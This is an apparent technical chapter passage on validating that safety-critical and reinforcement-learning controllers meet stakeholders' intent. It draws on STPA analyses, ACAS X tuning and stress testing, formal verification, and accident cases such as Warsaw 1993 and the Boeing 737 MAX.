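Fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis focus on how parts fail. A teaching example from Bowers and Thomas shows what such methods may miss. A drone is returning to an aircraft carrier with little fuel. Its software has no crosswind measurement, so it estimates the crosswind at the landing site from the drone's sideslip at altitude. The estimated wind is too strong for a landing, so the software aborts. The remote operator could force a landing but has heard from the ground that the wind is fine, and so expects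 the drone to land. If the operator requests another landing without forcing it, the software will abort again.

No component fails in this example. The designers considered a crosswind sensor redundant because of their domain assumption that sideslip at altitude matches the wind at the landing site. STPA leads analysts to this assumption by making them explain why the software would abort at such a bad time. They can then add requirements to measure the crosswind, give it less weight when fuel is low, and warn the operator before an abort.

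McCafferty and Bumgardner compared STPA with traditional test hazard analysis on a remotely piloted, 1:8.5-scale model of an Airbus A320. The aircraft had a conventional autopilot and no learned controller. The team examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways they could be unsafe. STPA took significantly more time than a traditional analysis, and each newcomer needed another 10 to 15 hours to learn the method.

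Drawing the control structure exposed mistakes in the team's understanding of its own aircraft. Members had thought a "Datalink Management Unit" was a controller, but it was a network switch. They also disagreed about whether a roll command moved the flaps. The engineer who had written the software found that the command was in the code but disabled. Such discoveries matter for Intent because people who misunderstand a system may write requirements that seem sensible but do not fit the actual system.

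The team also found that a display showed whether the automatic guidance was healthy, but not whether it was in control. The XQ-58A had nearly the same gap, which suggests that STPA is good at exposing missing feedback about who or what is in control. However, McCafferty and Bumgardner knew of the XQ-58A paper and may have been looking for the problem.

These reports are weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. McCafferty and Bumgardner judge that it probably identifies more risks, but they don't count what each method found. The XQ-58A team applied STPA after the usual safety assessments, so all its findings were things those assessments had missed. But a second analysis with any method might have found something, especially with up to 11 days of the test team's attention. A fair comparison would give separate teams the same system and the same time, and count the real hazards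 each team found.

McCafferty and Bumgardner warn that STPA did not show them whether they had built the right system. For example, it led them to discuss whether the batteries had enough capacity, but they could not use it to choose the batteries. An applicant who used STPA alone would have a better list of dangers but little evidence about the rest of what the stakeholders want.

### Where the analysts look

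Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers selected from an initial 144. Road vehicles were the most common subject. All 31 papers used STPA to produce safety requirements, and four also derived test cases. Only two modelled the development of the system as well as its operation, and none analysed the internal workings of the learned component.

Qi and colleagues regard both omissions as gaps, because the cause of a learned component's failure may lie in how people trained it. Their own version, DeepSTPA, adds the developers to the control structure. The unsafe control actions for an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning then include "Incomplete reward function design", for example when a developer neglects a secondary goal. Analysts therefore have to examine the reward function, but the method does not identify which goal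 is missing.

DeepSTPA also divides the network into layers. The resulting requirements include replaying past experience during training and balancing exploration against the use of known good actions. These may improve the policy, but they describe how to train a network rather than what the brakes must do, so they add little to the evidence for Intent. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, based on their own comparison with a published analysis of emergency braking. They report no trial with independent analysts.

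### When can the analysts stop?

One objection to all these results is that they depend on who did the analysis, and that no rule determines when it is finished. The model A320 project supports this objection. The team began with five hazards and added two later, one of them the danger to ground staff from electricity, radio-frequency radiation and propellers. It limited the scope partly because time and money were short. Paul and colleagues also conceded that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions for their runway system is complete.

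Supporters of STPA can reply that it is more systematic than asking experts what might go wrong. Qi and colleagues regard the four types of unsafe control action as complete, so an analyst can apply four prompts to each of 33 commands, 132 in all, and show that none was skipped. This provides a stopping rule of sorts, but the prompts cover only the commands in the diagram, and each prompt can have any number of contexts. For example, low fuel makes an aborted landing unsafe, and so might a damaged wing or a second aircraft behind. Finding the causes of unsafe control actions is even more open-ended, and Qi and colleagues accept that a fuller list would need experts in reinforcement learning.

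The written record of the analysis makes some omissions easy to find. Each hazard should lead to at least one constraint, and an assessor can check this without knowing much about the system. In the RL-STPA example, the three hazards are violating the minimum separation, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Both system-level constraints concern separation, so the other two hazards have no constraint.

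Analysts using STPA also leave out probabilities at first. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that this stopped people from dismissing a case by saying "the operator would never do that" and made them consider when an operator might. Leaving out probabilities reduces one source of bias, but somebody still has to decide later which risks warrant a design change.

None of the studies described here had two teams analyse the same system independently, so they do not show how much the results vary between analysts. An applicant could commission two independent analyses and use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. As with reviewers, this estimate needs caution because the teams may share blind spots. Hobbs and colleagues took half of their hazards from earlier work, which is sensible but makes shared blind spots more likely, since a hazard the earlier analysts missed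 could be missed again.

Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, attended by the test team, the operators and experts on the system. An applicant could also record how many new constraints each session added. If the last session brought in people with different experience and still added none, that would be modest evidence that the list contains nearly all the constraints such people can imagine. Simulation search can also test the list, because every harmful run it produces should match a scenario the analysts wrote down.

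## Searching simulations for behaviour nobody wanted

A simulator can produce far more runs than analysts can imagine, and some may show harm that is not on any hazard list. Whether anyone notices that harm depends on how a program identifies bad runs. An ordinary test reports runs that violate a requirement, so it finds only behaviour that somebody has already ruled out. For example, a test that treats SR2 as a limit on each stay will always pass the delivery mission with three 10-step stays in unsafe zones.

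Formal verification of a trained network has the same limitation. Landers and Doryab (2023) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* that engineers use deep networks for functions they cannot define precisely, so nobody can prove that a network computes the right function. Verification tools instead check chosen properties, typically that something bad never happens or that something good eventually does, and somebody still has to decide what counts as bad or good.

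### A judge outside the specification

A search for behaviour that meets every requirement but is still unwanted needs a person or rule that can reject a run for reasons outside the specification. Stakeholders cannot watch millions of runs, so engineers use experts, an older controller or accident outcomes instead.

Experts can recognise a fault they have never written down. But they have time to review perhaps a few hundred simulation runs, so a program has to select which ones they see.

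If an older controller exists, a program can put it and the learned controller in the same situations, over any number of runs, and report where they behave differently. A difference does not show which controller is wrong, and the comparison misses any fault that both share.

Stakeholders reject an accident outcome, such as two aircraft passing dangerously close, whatever caused it. Searching for accidents misses behaviour that is unwanted for other reasons, such as a stream of needless alarms. The simulator also has to model the harm. A simulator that modelled how radiation damages the goods could flag the delivery mission with three stays, even though SR2 permits it.

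The developers of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, used all of these judges.

### A table of advice computed from costs

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Its logic is a large collection of hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the design reflects the air traffic of the 1990s and now produces many needless alerts in busy areas. The rules are also hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one new version with only a few changes took nearly six years. The FAA began formal research on the replacement, ACAS X, in 2009.

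The ACAS X developers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and a cost function that assigns a large cost to a near collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. For vertical advice, the state consists of five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. A program divides the possible states into a grid. It works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet, calculating the expected cost of each advisory at every grid point, and stores the results in a table. In flight, a computer looks up the current state in the table once per second and selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

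ACAS X therefore closely resembles a DRL controller. Its cost function corresponds to a reward function, its probabilistic model corresponds to a training simulator, and its table is the policy. ACAS X is easier to diagnose because its calculation finds the best policy for its model, apart from errors due to the grid, while reinforcement learning may fail to find the best policy. If the table gives bad advice, the cause must be in the costs, the model or the grid.

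Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues were part of the independent team that the FAA appointed to check ACAS X. *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (2017), their paper, reports that the system had no precisely stated requirements. Its informal goal was to improve on TCAS in both safety and alerting, so the developers had to discover much of the desired behaviour as they went along.

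### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe nine versions of the table, which the developers produced over 15 months. After each round, they simulated the new table and TCAS in identical encounters. To measure safety, they generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. To measure disruption to normal traffic, they replayed more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters from 21 busy areas around airports.

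The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

By this measure, even the first table was substantially safer than TCAS, but its advice was unacceptable. It issued nearly five times as many reversals, which change the advice from climb to descend or vice versa. It also issued 54% more advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to do. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict.

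The developers examined hundreds of encounters by hand, and they found the ones in which the two systems differed substantially especially useful. They decided that a reversal is acceptable only if the other aircraft manoeuvred after the first advisory and made it unsafe, because otherwise the system should have chosen better advice at the start. When reviewers found a bad pattern, engineers wrote a general requirement that a program could check in every encounter.

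The developers raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. TCAS already allowed only one reversal in response to a change in the encounter's geometry, but the original cost function evidently lacked this limit. Engineers who replace a conventional controller with a DRL controller could lose requirements in the same way if only the old code records them.

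The first three tables also issued more advisories to climb or descend than TCAS did, although they issued fewer alerts overall. In response, the developers added a term to the cost function that penalized an advisory more heavily the more it differed from the aircraft's current vertical speed.

| Risk ratio after the ninth round | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions that the system's advice caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
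| Near collisions that it failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Total as reported | 3.60% | 1.48% |

The total risk ratio was 59% lower than for TCAS, and there were 28% fewer disruptive climb and descend advisories. Holland and colleagues give the reduction in all alerts as 50% in one place and 59% in another, and the reduction in reversals as 68% and 65%.

The developers did not assume that TCAS was always right. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure, but the ninth table strengthened its advice 6% more often than TCAS did. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest advice that should work and strengthens it if necessary. The comparison also exposed faults in TCAS. In nearly 40% of the encounters in which TCAS told a pilot to cross altitudes, ACAS X gave no advice, and in many of these the aircraft would have passed at a safe horizontal distance.

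### Adaptive stress testing

Near collisions are so rare with a good controller that random simulation may not produce any. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used a second learning program to search for them. The controller stays fixed while the second program chooses the disturbances, such as the other pilot's turns and climbs. The program's reward is highest when it reaches a bad event by the most likely path. A search that ignored likelihood could return many absurd cases, such as a driver who swerves into an oncoming car.

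The objective is to choose disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂, … that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

subject to the run ending in the bad event. Here sₜ is the state at step t, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) that the model gives to the disturbance in that state. Reinforcement learning adds rewards, so the reward at each step is the logarithm of this probability. Maximising a sum of logarithms also maximises the product. When the run ends, the learner receives a fixed bonus if the bad event occurred. If not, it receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

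Suppose that, at the last step before two aircraft pass, the other aircraft either stays level, with probability 0.9, or descends, with probability 0.1. If it stays level, they miss by 800 feet. If it descends, there is a near collision. With the bonus set to zero, the totals are

level: ln 0.9 − 800 ≈ −800.1

descent: ln 0.1 + 0 ≈ −2.3

The descent is better for the learner. Another path to a near collision that needed two disturbances, each with probability 0.1, would score −4.6, so the search would rank the single descent higher.

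The learner has to discover these totals by trying things. It builds a tree of partial runs, and at each branch it selects the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total that followed this disturbance in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the learner has tried the disturbance there, and c controls how much it explores. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. Suppose that in 100 visits the learner has tried disturbance A 90 times, with an average of −40, and disturbance B 10 times, with an average of −60. The formula gives −17.4 for A and 7.9 for B, so the learner tries B again despite its lower average. If the new run earns −5, B's average rises to −55.

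The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software that did not reveal its internal state. The learner therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of setting each disturbance directly. The same seeds produce the same run, so experts can replay a failure and study it.

### What the stress tests found

Lee and colleagues searched simulated encounters for near collisions and found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The simulations began with aircraft on course for a conflict, and the learner then made the conflict worse, so the shares of 18% and 25% do not measure risk. A search that finds no near collision doesn't prove that the encounter is safe.

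One failure arose from how ACAS X coordinates aircraft. It works in pairs, with one aircraft sending the other an instruction not to climb or not to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting instructions from two others is supposed to stay level while they go around it. In some runs, all three aircraft received conflicting instructions, so they all followed the same vertical speed and closed on each other. Every aircraft did what the rules required, so the rules were inadequate. The developers already knew about this problem, which also affects TCAS, but the search found it without using that knowledge.

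For other failures, it was unclear what people would want. In some runs, two aircraft were about to pass at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. The developers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in such encounters, but pilots would then receive more alerts in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues consider these cases rare enough to accept. Katz and colleagues say the balance between safety and disruption should depend on the needs of stakeholders, including the FAA, a European research programme, equipment vendors and pilots' associations. They point to methods for finding out what balance these groups prefer.

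Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulators with the same seeds. The learner's reward was high if one system had a near collision while the other kept the aircraft far apart. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, they found 39 failures of TCAS.

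All 28 ACAS X failures were judged to be very rare in operation, but some revealed a drawback of the tuning. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before it gives advice, which spares pilots many needless alerts. If an aircraft is climbing or descending steeply, the delay can leave too little time to respond. In one run, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS alerted both pilots early enough to prevent the near collision, but ACAS X did not.

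Average risk figures can hide such a weakness. MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared the version of ACAS X used in these parallel tests with TCAS on three sets of simulated encounters:

| Set | Encounters | Near-collision probability, TCAS | Near-collision probability, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (US radar model) | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
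| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

ACAS X was safer on all three, but the size of the benefit varied by a factor of three. An applicant who reports a reduction in risk should therefore also report which encounters were used to measure it.

### Comparing the table with safe geometry

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved which positions and speeds guarantee that a pilot who follows a given advisory will avoid a near collision, provided that both aircraft fly straight courses. They then compared these safe regions with ACAS X's advice at 648,591,384,375 grid points.

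For pilots who react after three seconds, about 2.3% of the points (more than 15 billion) were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe although safer advice was available. Many of these would not lead to a near collision in practice, because ACAS X can correct its advice later, whereas the analysis assumes that the first advisory stays in force forever.

In one counterexample, the pilot was climbing and planned to cross the other aircraft's altitude. The table issued an advisory not to climb. Levelling off put the two aircraft on a collision course, with a near collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the two aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving it.

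Kouskoulas and colleagues extended the analysis to encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X. They examined 589,560 points and found 29,295 where safer advice was available. Full simulations of these cases produced 3,301 near collisions. In all of them, the aircraft were approaching each other slowly in the horizontal direction, at 10 to 200 feet per second. At 100 feet per second, two aircraft can stay dangerously close horizontally for up to 10 seconds, and the system's assumptions about this duration were wrong.

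The same team's earlier analysis had found hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions in early versions of ACAS X that standard simulation and testing had missed. A simulation that samples typical traffic rarely covers unusual geometry, whereas the formal comparison treats every grid point equally. But the developers were not going to remove every counterexample, so the team stopped trying to prove the whole system safe and began to describe the compromises in the design, which people then have to accept or reject.

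### Specification gaps and implementation faults

An unwanted run can have several causes, and only some of them count against Intent:

| Finding | Cause |
|---|---|
| Ten reversals in 21 seconds | Specification gap: nothing in the cost function prohibited repeated reversals |
| Three aircraft with conflicting messages | Specification gap: the coordination rules did not cover this case |
| Advice that turned a planned crossing into a near collision | Implementation fault: the aim was clear, but the table estimated the timing badly |
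| Near collisions between slowly converging aircraft | False domain assumption about how long aircraft stay close |
| Late advice during steep climbs | Compromise between safety and needless alerts, which stakeholders have to judge |

The classification can change when one organisation hands its work to another. RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the new standard in September 2018. Katz and colleagues explain that the standard prescribes the logic, so manufacturers look up advice in the supplied table instead of designing the logic themselves. A badly calculated entry is an implementation fault for the original developers, but it is part of the specification for a manufacturer. A manufacturer's product that copies the entry exactly has Correctness but lacks Intent.

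The table is large, so researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate it using less memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) developed a way to check whether such a network ever gives unsafe advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that a network for a version that gives turning advice to uncrewed aircraft was unsafe. Unsafe advice from a network can be an implementation fault, where the network departs from a sound table, or a fault in the table that the network has reproduced.

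Without such a table, an assessor of a DRL controller has to compare each unwanted run with the requirements, as with an exploited reward. A stress test that reports only violations of requirements provides evidence about Correctness but little about Intent, even if it runs for months. It is more useful if it searches for an accident outcome that the requirements do not mention, or if people review a sample of the compliant runs.

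### Working backwards from the policy

A search for accidents will miss unwanted behaviour that does no immediate harm. Engineers can look for such behaviour by describing what the finished policy does and checking whether the requirements cover each kind of behaviour.

The ACAS X developers looked for unwanted behaviour using diagrams that show the advice for each altitude and each time before the aircraft pass. When both aircraft are level and 500 feet apart vertically, TCAS always alerts and ACAS X does not. This separation is normal in some US traffic, so the developers could see from the diagram that they had removed a common source of needless alerts.

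Katz and colleagues show a similar diagram for a simplified policy that can only advise climbing, descending or nothing. In one region, just before a collision, the policy gives no advice because alerts are penalised and neither manoeuvre would help. Stakeholders might still want the system to advise something, in case a pilot can do more than the model assumes. A reviewer who sees this region in the diagram can ask them whether they do.

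Such diagrams are practical when the state has five quantities, but not when it has 48, as in the delivery vehicle. Engineers could instead record the vehicle's sensor readings and wheel speeds over many runs and fit simple rules to them. If they found a rule such as "reverse when the obstacle is close ahead", the reviewer would ask the operators about reversing, which SR1 to SR3 do not cover.

A fitted rule only approximates the policy. If it predicts 98% of the policy's actions, the dangerous ones may be among the other 2%. Reviewers often misread formal rules, so they should also see example runs. A stakeholder has to agree to an inferred rule before it becomes a requirement, as with any specification generated from existing behaviour.

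Behaviour can also go unseen between the points that anyone has examined, even within the foreseeable operating conditions. ACAS X calculates its scores between grid points by interpolation, and Jeannin and colleagues show that an advisory can be best in the middle of a grid cell without being best at any corner. A simple example has two grid points and three advisories, with higher scores better:

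| Advisory | Grid point 1 | Halfway | Grid point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Level off | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Someone who checked only the grid points would miss the advice to level off. Engineers can calculate what interpolation will do, but a neural network is harder to predict. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* (2022) warns that inputs absent from training may activate a network in new ways and produce dangerous outputs. It would therefore make sense to test a DRL controller on states between those in training and show reviewers any behaviour that does not fit a known pattern.

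### Conditions the simulator leaves out

A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. In the ACAS X stress tests, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots always obeyed advisories, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. A search of that simulator could not find an accident like the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which a pilot followed an air traffic controller instead of the collision avoidance system. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that logic optimised for perfectly predictable pilots can be less safe when real pilots respond differently.

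Omissions can also make a simulator too pessimistic. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it tells them to manoeuvre, but the stress tests did not model the effect of these warnings. Lee and colleagues therefore think that sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts.

Which failure the search finds most likely also depends on the simulator's probabilities. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. Suppose a pilot makes a certain mistake with probability 0.01 at each step. The model then gives two mistakes in a row a probability of 0.0001. If fatigue causes the mistakes, and the second follows the first half the time, the real probability is 0.005, or 50 times higher. Unless the simulated state includes fatigue, the search will underestimate the probability of this path and may report a less important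 one instead.

For established aircraft, developers can base the probabilities on radar records. Katz and colleagues note that there may be too little data for new types of aircraft, so modellers have to rely on expert knowledge. Many DRL controllers will be for new kinds of vehicle, so their developers will have the same difficulty.

Flight tests can correct some of a simulator's errors. The ACAS X developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests and used the data to update their simulation tools. For safety, however, they flew only encounters in which the aircraft could stay well separated throughout. The simulator therefore had the least support from flight data where a wrong prediction would be most dangerous.

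## Accidents and operating experience

In operation, controllers meet conditions that nobody put into the simulator. When one of these conditions contributes to an accident, investigators reconstruct what each system did, which shows whether a controller broke its specification or followed a bad one. The best-documented cases of a bad specification involve conventional controllers.

### Lufthansa 2904 at Warsaw

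On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the aircraft as serviceable. Its braking devices worked only under conditions that were meant to show it was on the ground:

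| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift | The aircraft's weight has compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, or the main wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The aircraft's weight has compressed both shock absorbers |
| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | The wheels on both sides are turning faster than 80% of a computed reference speed |

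It took a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress one shock absorber.

Pilots who landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed. They had a tailwind of about 18 knots and banked right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. Because the wings were still producing lift, the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers then began working, followed about four seconds later by the wheel brakes. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots.

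A rough calculation suggests that, without the delay, the aircraft could have stopped on the runway. It decelerated at about 1.9 m/s² between the second contact and the end of the runway. At that rate, braking from the first contact would have stopped it about 40 metres before the end. At the commission's average for the roll-out, 2.1 m/s², it would have stopped about 210 metres before the end.

The rule prevented the crew from deploying the reversers in flight, which would be dangerous. But the requirement was wrong, because it also stopped them from using spoilers and reversers during a landing that needed both. It relied on the domain assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon has either weight on both landing gears or fast-turning wheels. The bank and the high speed delayed the weight on the left gear. The commission believes that the tyres were also aquaplaning, probably from the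 start, and a wheel that slides on water may not spin up.

The thrust-reverser example from the University of York lists crosswinds, banked landings and aquaplaning, but it appeared 26 years after the accident. STPA could have exposed the gap without hindsight, because it prompts analysts to consider both when a command is dangerous and when its absence is. Analysts who considered only the danger of deployment in the air would have kept making the rule stricter. A rule that is too loose can be just as harmful, as in 1999, when the Mars Polar Lander shut down its landing engine too early because its software wrongly detected a touchdown.

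The commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions". It found that the tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit and that the crew could still have abandoned the landing after touchdown. It listed the limits on the braking systems and the manual's poor information about landing distances as factors that affected the crew's actions. Calling the braking rule a specification gap is therefore an interpretation, although the commission did find that the crew could not override the rule in an emergency, and it asked the manufacturer to consider an override. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reanalysed the report and concluded that some fundamental causal factors appear in its body but not in its conclusions.

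### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS was meant to make the MAX feel and pitch like the previous model, which was the basis for the MAX's certification. On both flights, MCAS responded to faulty sensor data.

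The hazard assessments had considered unintended operation of MCAS but relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise it and respond. The crews had faced several alarms and alerts at once, and Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said that they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", as the Flight Safety Foundation reports. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* urged the FAA in September 2019 to address this weakness.

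In Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the aircraft stay under control even if MCAS acted wrongly, and the domain assumptions included a prompt and correct response from the crew. The requirement may well have followed from the assumptions, but the one about the crew was false. It also hid missing requirements for limits on MCAS, because pilots were expected to override it reliably. Boeing later made MCAS compare two sensors and restricted how often it could act.

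Writing out the assumption would have exposed it to criticism, but logic could not have shown that it was false. That required testing typical pilots in a simulator with every alert that the sensor fault would set off. According to Aerospace America, Boeing did not do this during the original certification. A reviewer who followed the rules might not have asked for such a test, since the NTSB found that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions but gave no clear direction on multiple alerts.

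The NTSB published these findings while the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations were still under way, so they concern the assessment process and don't fully explain the causes. Later interpretations differ about how foreseeable the problem was. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, NASA's Lorraine Prokop classes the MAX accidents as an "unknown-unknown", a problem a project could not reasonably have discovered in advance. That classification is hard to accept if a simulator session with the right alerts would have revealed the problem.

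### How often requirements are at fault

Single accidents can't show how common such gaps are. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (Lutz and Mikulski) examined anomalies after launch on seven spacecraft. Prokop collected incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace, in which software behaved unexpectedly. *Functional Complexity Failures and Automation Surprises* (Sherry and Mauro, 2015) studied airliners that slowed down until they stalled, without any structural or mechanical fault.

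| Study | Sample | Finding most relevant to Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Lutz | 87 safety-related errors on Voyager, 122 on Galileo | Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the errors that involved recognising requirements |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 189 of the most critical anomaly reports | 11 (6%) led to new requirements for the flight software |
| Prokop | 55 incidents | In 22 (40%), extra code could have prevented the problem |
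| Sherry and Mauro | 19 stall accidents | No consistent trigger, and no single change that would have prevented them all |

These shares measure different things, so their average would be meaningless. Lutz's "nearly half" applies to a subset of the errors. About half of all the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were behavioural faults, in which the software had the required function but performed it wrongly. These are failures of Correctness, although Lutz traced most of them, along with omitted operations and wrong limits, to people who had not recognised or understood the requirements. Wrong values for a condition or limit were especially dangerous, as 73% of them were safety-related. The 20-step limit for the delivery vehicle is such a value.

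Of the 189 post-launch reports, 44 led to changes in the flight software, and 15 of those changes affected only the code. All 11 requirement changes added a new requirement rather than correcting an existing one. Seven were for rare events and four were to compensate for hardware. In one case, debris interfered with a spacecraft's ability to work out its position. In another, both units of a redundant pair failed, and the resulting flood of messages overflowed a queue. Lutz and Mikulski infer that testing had removed most of the faulty requirements. They find it hard to see how better requirements work during development could have prevented the rest.

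Prokop's 40% includes other omissions as well as missing requirements. In 2007, for example, the navigation and communication systems of F-22 fighters failed when the aircraft crossed the international date line. Prokop doubts that a requirement should have mentioned the date line, and suggests that a realistic test might have been a better way to find the error. The classification is subjective, and the sample contains only incidents with credible public documentation. Prokop counts nine incidents (16%) as unknown-unknowns, including the 2012 crash of a Tupolev Tu-204 in Moscow, where the thrust reversers did not deploy because the aircraft touched down lightly in a crosswind. A similar landing had occurred at Warsaw 19 years earlier, so whether a gap counts as "unknown" can depend on which accident reports people had read.

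Specification gaps are also hard to count from accident reports. In a paper on spacecraft accidents, Leveson notes that investigators blamed the software in several reports but never examined how it was developed. A specification gap in such a case would appear only as "software error".

For control systems with no failed equipment, Sherry, Baldo and colleagues, in *Mitigating Design Error Archetypes in the Development of Explainable-Machine Learning (X-ML) Systems*, describe three kinds of design error. They give examples of each, but no sample size or shares:

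- The system lacks an input. Before windshear alerts became mandatory, neither crews nor automation could distinguish windshear from ordinary strong wind.
- It has the inputs but does not cover some combination of them. On a Turkish Airlines flight, the automation did not resolve a conflict between two measurements of altitude.
- It covers the combination but has no suitable response to it.

Sherry and colleagues place a 2017 collision in Las Vegas in the middle group. A truck backing into an alley hit an autonomous shuttle bus. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the truck driver's manoeuvre and expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. Sherry and colleagues' own interpretation is that neither the shuttle's design nor its test cases included a truck reversing in this way.

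The same team also shows how a test can miss the same situations as the design it checks. In *Collaborative Functional Design Using Explainable Machine Learning (X-ML)*, Sherry, Baldo and colleagues (2020) trained a model by supervised learning to select an aircraft's guidance and control modes. The data came from about 18,000 simulated scenarios, increased to 26,000 by repeating rare events. The model classified all 2,602 test cases correctly but still lacked behaviour for situations missing from the data. A DRL controller trained and tested in the same simulator faces the same problem.

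### Learned controllers on real equipment

Most published trials of DRL controllers on real equipment are short. The XQ-58A flight is one example. In another, reported by DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in 2022, a DRL controller shaped the plasma in an experimental fusion device in Lausanne by adjusting its magnetic coils. In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. In October 2025 the University of Würzburg tested a DRL controller that turned a small satellite in orbit.

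Trials like these show that a policy trained in simulation can work on the real machine. They are mainly evidence for Correctness, because a plasma that lasts seconds or a satellite test that lasts minutes gives the policy little chance to encounter a condition nobody had foreseen.

Google's data centres provide a longer record with a related kind of controller. Its deep networks predict the effects of possible cooling settings, and a separate program chooses among them, so it is not strictly a DRL controller. At first the system only recommended settings, which people applied. Google and DeepMind wrote in 2018 that operators had found this took too much effort and supervision. The system then began to apply the settings itself, within safety limits the operators had defined. It became clear only through use that the operators needed savings without extra work. Meeting that need created others,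 such as a way for operators to take back control.

### From a surprise to a new requirement

Operation can keep testing Intent if somebody looks for evidence against the specification, and the domain assumptions are a good place to start. Lutz and Mikulski point to earlier work by Fickas and Feather on monitoring requirements while a system runs, and leave open how far it could anticipate rare events. A monitor compares an assumption with measurements and reports when they disagree:

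| Assumption | What to record |
|---|---|
| Both landing gears take weight soon after touchdown | The time between the first and second contact, on every landing |
| Pilots respond promptly when MCAS acts wrongly | Response times in simulator sessions with all the alerts |
| The delivery site has one obstacle | Range readings that a single obstacle cannot explain |
| Nobody handles the delivery vehicle while its motors have power | Operators' reports, because the vehicle has no sensor that detects people |

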